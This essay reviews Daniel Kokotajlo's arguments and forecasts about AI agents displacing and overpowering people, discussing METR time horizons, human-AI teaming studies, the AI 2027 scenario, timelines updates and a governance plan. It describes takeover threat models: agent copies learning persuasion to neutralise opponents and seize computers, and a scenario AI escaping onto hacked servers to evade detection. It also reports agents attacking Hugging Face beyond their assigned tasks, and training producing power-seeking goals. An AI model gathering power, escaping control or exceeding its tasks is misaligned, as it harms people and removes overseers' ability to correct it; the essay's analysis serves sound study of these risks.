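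Kokotajlo also compared people with horses, which lost their place in transport even though breeding and horseshoes had improved them. The comparison is a fair reply to a reader who suggested connecting AI tools directly to the brain, because improving a component may not save it from a replacement that improves faster. But horses supplied power, while people decided where to go, owned the roads and wrote the traffic laws. Kokotajlo accepted that regulation could keep certain tools from AI agents, and said he was predicting what would happen by default.

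Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued in 2023 that tools and agents would specialise rather than compete. He thought that training a model to predict a fixed body of text was an extremely efficient way of turning computation into intelligence, so large models without agency would supply most of the intelligence. He described GPT-3.5 as an "intelligence forklift" that had used 99.9 per cent of the computation, with a light adapter that made it a useful chatbot. This division of labour has become less clear since then, because reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the success of its attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. Even in its original form, the argument doesn't rule out agents outcompeting people with tools, because an agent could use the large model as a tool too.

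The LessWrong post *Decomposing Agency* divides an agent into goals, awareness of the situation, planning and the ability to act, and discusses which of these could come from different systems. A person might supply the goals and the facts, and get a plan from a machine that has no goals of its own. This seems possible, because people can work out how a burglar would enter their house without wanting to burgle it. According to the post, developers may find it hard in practice to build a strong planner that has no aims of its own. Splitting the parts could make the whole system easier to inspect, but it doesn't make the person any faster, and software could supply the goals and facts too.

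### What agents can do alone

METR has tried to measure how much of the human part AI can already do, at least in software. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks and tested AI agents on the same ones. They defined an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Their fitted curve amounts to

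*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. High reliability is much more demanding. If *b* is 1, an agent with a twelve-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of three hours.

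OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best systems' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the twelve-hour figure literally. METR had too few long tasks, so the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

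The overall trend is more reliable than the figure for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But an error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from three minutes to thirty is much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours.

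The more serious limitation for Kokotajlo's argument is that METR chose self-contained problems with clear criteria for success, and timed people who were new to them. Someone who has worked on a project for years knows much that isn't in the instructions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November, with longer tasks and some that call for judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI systems and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

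Figures from inside the companies show a similar weakness. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used benchmark scores to estimate the 80 per cent horizons that METR's method would give for the companies' models. His estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times the horizon Google found in its own. The comparison may be too harsh, because no system can reach 80 per cent if a quarter of a company's real tasks are impossible for anybody. Still, an agent that does well on tidy problems evidently loses much of its advantage in ordinary work.

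People still have work to do. METR found that on tasks that take people about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A person who can tell these groups apart can delegate the first and do the second themselves. OpenAI reported that its people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

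### People and AI together

None of these measurements compares an agent with a person who has good AI tools. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) comes closer. It collects 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also fell short on tasks that involved making decisions, and did better on tasks that involved creating something.

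In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it gained almost nothing from a tool that could outperform them. But somebody had already examined the patients and written down the relevant facts, so the trial tested GPT-4 only on the part of the work that suits it.

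These results are the best support for Kokotajlo's prediction, since they suggest that as AI improves, people increasingly make its answers worse by changing them. The AI tested is now old, which probably strengthens the point. But most of the people had little practice with the systems, and an organisation that kept losing to agents could learn when to accept the AI's answer.

The human share of the work can shrink quickly. For example, in October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic problem in logic needs exponential time. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, writing about 14 million tokens, or fragments of text. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The website that hosts the paper labels human understanding of it as "some parts", but a proof checker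 has verified the result, so its correctness doesn't depend on anybody's understanding. But a single success can't show whether an expert working with the same model would have done better.

People will probably become dispensable first in mathematics, because a computer can check the answers. A company choosing a product or a government choosing a policy has no such check, and may wait years to learn whether the choice was good. Agents could still replace people with tools in these roles before they make better choices than those people do, because agents are faster and rivals would be using them too.

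## Why agents could take power, and how his later forecasts treat them

An AI agent that replaces a manager still works for its owner. But in the last post of the sequence, Kokotajlo argued that AI agents only mildly better than people would be powerful enough to take over the world if they wanted to. His argument is short and relies on an analogy.

### A slightly better fire

Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine a magical fire called Magefyre. It works like ordinary fire, but it burns a little hotter, throws sparks a little farther and catches on more kinds of fuel. A city is already burning when a wizard starts a small Magefyre in one corner. Kokotajlo expected the Magefyre to burn more of the city than the ordinary fire, despite its late start. Similarly, new strains of COVID overtook older strains that began with far more hosts.

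Agents in his sense are also chain reactions, which feed on money, data and influence as a fire feeds on wood. He supposed that each agent has an overall score for how quickly and reliably it gathers these resources and uses them to gather more. Small differences in this score lead to large differences in outcome in the long run. He thought the long run would feel surprisingly short, as it did when the Omicron variant of COVID overtook Delta.

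He allowed two exceptions. The whole city might burn down before the Magefyre has grown, or ordinary fire might surround the Magefyre at the start and use up the fuel nearby. So the outcome depends on how big a head start the ordinary fire has, and Kokotajlo gave no numbers for that. The figures here are an illustration, not his. If the older process starts *S* times as large and grows at rate *r* per period, a newcomer growing at rate *g* catches up after

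*n* = ln *S* / ln((1 + *g*) / (1 + *r*))

periods. Suppose the newcomer has size 1 and grows by 20 per cent a period, while the older process has size 1,000 and grows by 10 per cent. They draw level after about 80 periods, by which time the older process has grown about 2,000-fold. If the newcomer grows by only 11 per cent, it needs about 760 periods, and the older process would have to grow more than 10<sup>31</sup>-fold in the meantime. Finite resources would normally run out long before that, unless the newcomer could take them from its rival.

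An agent may be able to do that, because money, customers and computers can change hands, whereas burnt wood is gone. Kokotajlo's case is stronger than the analogy suggests in this respect. But the older process here is human society, and people, unlike a fire, can notice a newcomer, copy its methods or cut off its electricity, which weakens his case.

Kokotajlo didn't think an agent had to beat people at everything to take power. In his example, the agent uses 100 times as much computing power as a human brain, needs 100 times as much experience to learn anything, and can't process images or control a body. But the company that built it can run 100,000 copies that share what they learn. If none of their experience is redundant, they learn as fast as 1,000 people, and each copy ends up knowing everything the others have learned. Kokotajlo imagined them soon knowing more about strategy and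 persuasion than the people opposing them, then using that knowledge to neutralise those opponents and gain more computers and human helpers.

This agent starts with a company's data centres, so it has much less growing to do than one that starts small. It is more doubtful whether it could learn the skills it would need. Copies can practise programming all day against automatic tests, but they would get few chances to practise outmanoeuvring a government, and failing might get them switched off.

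### Cooperation and limited goals

The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov questioned whether the world rewards those who seek power. He wrote his reply to provoke thought and called it very speculative, and Kokotajlo commented on a draft. Vendrov measured power by biomass, the amount of living matter a species controls. Bacteria, plants and fungi hold more than 99 per cent of it without planning anything, but he set them aside as too slow or too simple to control their matter as animals do. After he roughly adjusted for size and speed, two groups stood out. Humans make up about half the biomass of large animals, and most of the rest is our livestock. Ants, termites and other social insects are 2 per cent of insect species but most of insect biomass. Vendrov attributed both successes to cooperation in very large numbers rather than planning, since ants can't plan and human societies do only a little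 central planning.

Humans also plan better than any other animal, so we can't tell from their success whether planning or cooperation mattered more. And they cooperate mostly with one another. Cattle have plenty of biomass but no control over what happens to them. One commenter noted that every successful group of cooperators they could think of, from cells to tribes, had a boundary and fierce competition outside it. Vendrov replied that symbiosis between species is common. But copies of a single AI might be the best cooperators, in which case his evidence would suggest that the copies will do well, but not that people will.

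His list of conditions that favour cooperation is more useful. It includes repeated dealings, shared values, binding commitments, and parties that can easily hurt but not easily destroy each other. AI agents might well cooperate with people who control their electricity and computers. Their cooperation becomes less reliable as they grow stronger, which is the situation Kokotajlo was worried about.

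Some agents might also have no use for power. An agent that only has to book a flight by Friday gains nothing from a larger share of the economy. One reader of the sequence distinguished goals that cover an unbounded part of the world, such as making as many paperclips as possible, from goals that don't. The reader's extreme example was an agent that cares only about some remote part of the multiverse. Kokotajlo doubted that even this agent would leave us alone, though he said the case needed more detail.

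His argument was stronger for difficult goals. He thought the best system for achieving them keeps its goal in a compartment, as a vehicle carries its cargo, and mostly ignores it while gathering resources. Booking a flight isn't difficult enough to need this, so the objection holds against any claim about all agents. But it is less reassuring about what will happen, because agents with limited goals gather fewer resources, and by the Magefyre argument they would lose to any ambitious agent that somebody else built.

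Kokotajlo saw a similar danger for agents that faithfully serve people. They may lose to agents that don't look after their owners, just as aircraft with cockpits may eventually lose to drones that don't need them. He hoped that the first agents to serve people well would prevent anyone from building agents that don't.

### From the analogy to a scenario

The Magefyre argument is about what agents could do. It gives no reason to think they would want to do it, and no dates. Kokotajlo tries to supply both in his forecasts.

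The earliest of these forecasts, Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021), appeared four months before the sequence's introduction and describes the coming years one at a time. Its AI models of 2024 aren't very agentic, and go off track when they write notes to themselves. By 2026, companies have combined the models' general knowledge with the agency of game-playing programs, and AI assistants finally work. In this story, people make agents deliberately and with some difficulty, which fits what happened better than the sequence's later conjecture that agency appears unless someone makes an effort to prevent it.

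The story got some dates wrong. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his later co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, AI first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo predicted. He had planned to continue the story past 2026. In a later note under *What 2026 looks like*, he explained that AI took over in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that he found the takeover difficult and confusing to write.

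Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI and resigned, partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote a new, much more detailed scenario. They mention the 2021 scenario as a lower-effort predecessor, but a link between *AI 2027* and the sequence can be inferred only from their shared author and their resemblance.

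The resemblance is close in places. A fictional company called OpenBrain trains AIs to speed up its own AI research. Its algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than normal with Agent-1, and three times as fast as normal with Agent-2. OpenBrain then runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Progress is still only four times as fast as normal, because of bottlenecks and because extra coding helps less and less. This is recognisably a chain reaction, and the number of copies is similar to the 100,000 in the sequence. But OpenBrain supplies the computers and wants the chain reaction to grow, so the agents don't have to start small and outgrow everyone else.

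The scenario also distinguishes ability from motive. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to copy itself onto hacked servers and avoid detection, but the team can't tell from its tests whether Agent-2 would "want" to. In the comments on *AI 2027*, a reader asked why a later system, Agent-4, doesn't resist when the company catches it and locks its shared memory. Kokotajlo suggested that it might be very good at AI research but not so good at corporate politics. The agent in the sequence also has uneven skills, but its strengths include strategy and persuasion.

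### What the agents would want

Kokotajlo's *AI Goals Forecast* (2025) accompanied the scenario and considered where Agent-3's goals might come from. He, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland estimated how likely each source was to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. Several sources could feature prominently at once, so the probabilities needn't add up to 100%.

| Source of the goals | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
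|---|---|---|---|
| The company's written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| The developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting rewarded in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward, or were useful for many goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The fifth row matters most for the Magefyre argument. In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. Kokotajlo thought training might similarly produce an AI that pursues resources for their own sake, even if every training task had a modest goal. The sequence had already allowed for this possibility, which supplies the motive missing from the Magefyre argument.

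It is only a possibility, though. Kokotajlo called predicting such goals more an art than a science, and three people who had written a scenario together gave estimates ranging from 5 to 50 per cent. He also moved away from the picture of an agent with one settled goal, giving an 80 per cent chance that Agent-3 would pursue different goals in different circumstances, like a company that maximises profit until a disaster strikes nearby. Such an agent might gather power in one setting and ignore it in another, which makes it harder to compare to a fire.

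### The forecasts of 2026

The scenario contains enough dates and numbers to be graded. Lifland and Kokotajlo's review of their own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), put progress in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which a later note revised to about 75 per cent. OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the prediction. The best score on one coding benchmark by mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, below the predicted 85. These grades measure the speed of progress, which could match the scenario even if AI never tried to take over.

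For the next stage, the forecasters needed a clearer milestone. They chose the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's published views then moved as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
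| August | Automated Coder | Median of November 2027 |
| September | AI automates the whole AI research process | About 50% by the end of 2028 |
| 10 November | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human ones | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| 27 November | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |

The rows don't form a single trend, because the milestones in the later rows are harder. For example, September's date is later than August's, but it is for automating research, which takes more than the automated coding in August's forecast.

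In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave faster growth in METR's time horizons as one reason for the change. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. By August the forecasters had a method they liked better, based on how much AI speeds up coding. If *u* is the present speed-up, *U* the speed-up that an Automated Coder would provide, and *D* the time in which *u* − 1 doubles, the milestone is

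*D* × log<sub>2</sub>((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

away. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave Kokotajlo's estimates as a speed-up of 2 now, 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of five months. That comes to about 21 months, or May 2028, and other methods helped bring his overall median forward to November 2027.

The evidence for the present speed-up was poor. A METR study had found a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. The forecast depends less on this figure than on the doubling time. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the milestone by only about a year, while a doubling time twice as long doubles the whole wait. Brendan Halstead's median date for the milestone was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, though Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that it would come after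 October 2070. All three assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could.

Kokotajlo also addressed agents' motives when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in September (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). About a thousand AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and he told the senators that the agents knew this was outside their assigned tasks. This is better evidence that agents will pursue things nobody asked for than anything in the sequence, but it falls far short of showing that they want lasting control. He asked for AI companies to be more transparent and to use much less of their computing power for AI research.

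Six weeks later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focused on the more advanced milestone of a superhuman AI researcher. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Even in Kokotajlo's August model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4 per cent chance of happening so soon. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

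Karthik Tadepalli replied in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that METR's report was evidence only about automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence later often think other fields will delay it, because AI will need data from outside AI research. The copies in Kokotajlo's 2022 example face the same problem, because they have to become good at strategy and persuasion as well as at whatever their company can easily test.

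Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a related doubt in a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave over 50 per cent. They disagreed mainly about whether better AIs could keep making AI research more productive with a roughly fixed supply of computers and data. In the sequence's terms, the question is whether the chain reaction can run for long on knowledge alone. Erdil thought it would probably need more of the other fuels, which take time to produce. Both men thought that even Erdil's lower figure called for a serious plan.

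### Plan A

Kokotajlo's team had published such a plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It is a recommendation in the form of a story, not a forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move existing chips to data centres that both can inspect. They jointly raise the permitted level of AI, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds. People use these AIs, kept under heavy guard, to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Around 2040, once people are confident of the result, they give AIs the final say over things like launching nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy.

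The plan resembles Kokotajlo's 2022 hope that trustworthy agents would keep dangerous ones from being built, but it requires people to control AI chips first. His team estimated that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A government could secretly use the rest to train a dangerous AI, though the team calculated that this would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. That risk is one reason the plan doesn't let the pause go on indefinitely.
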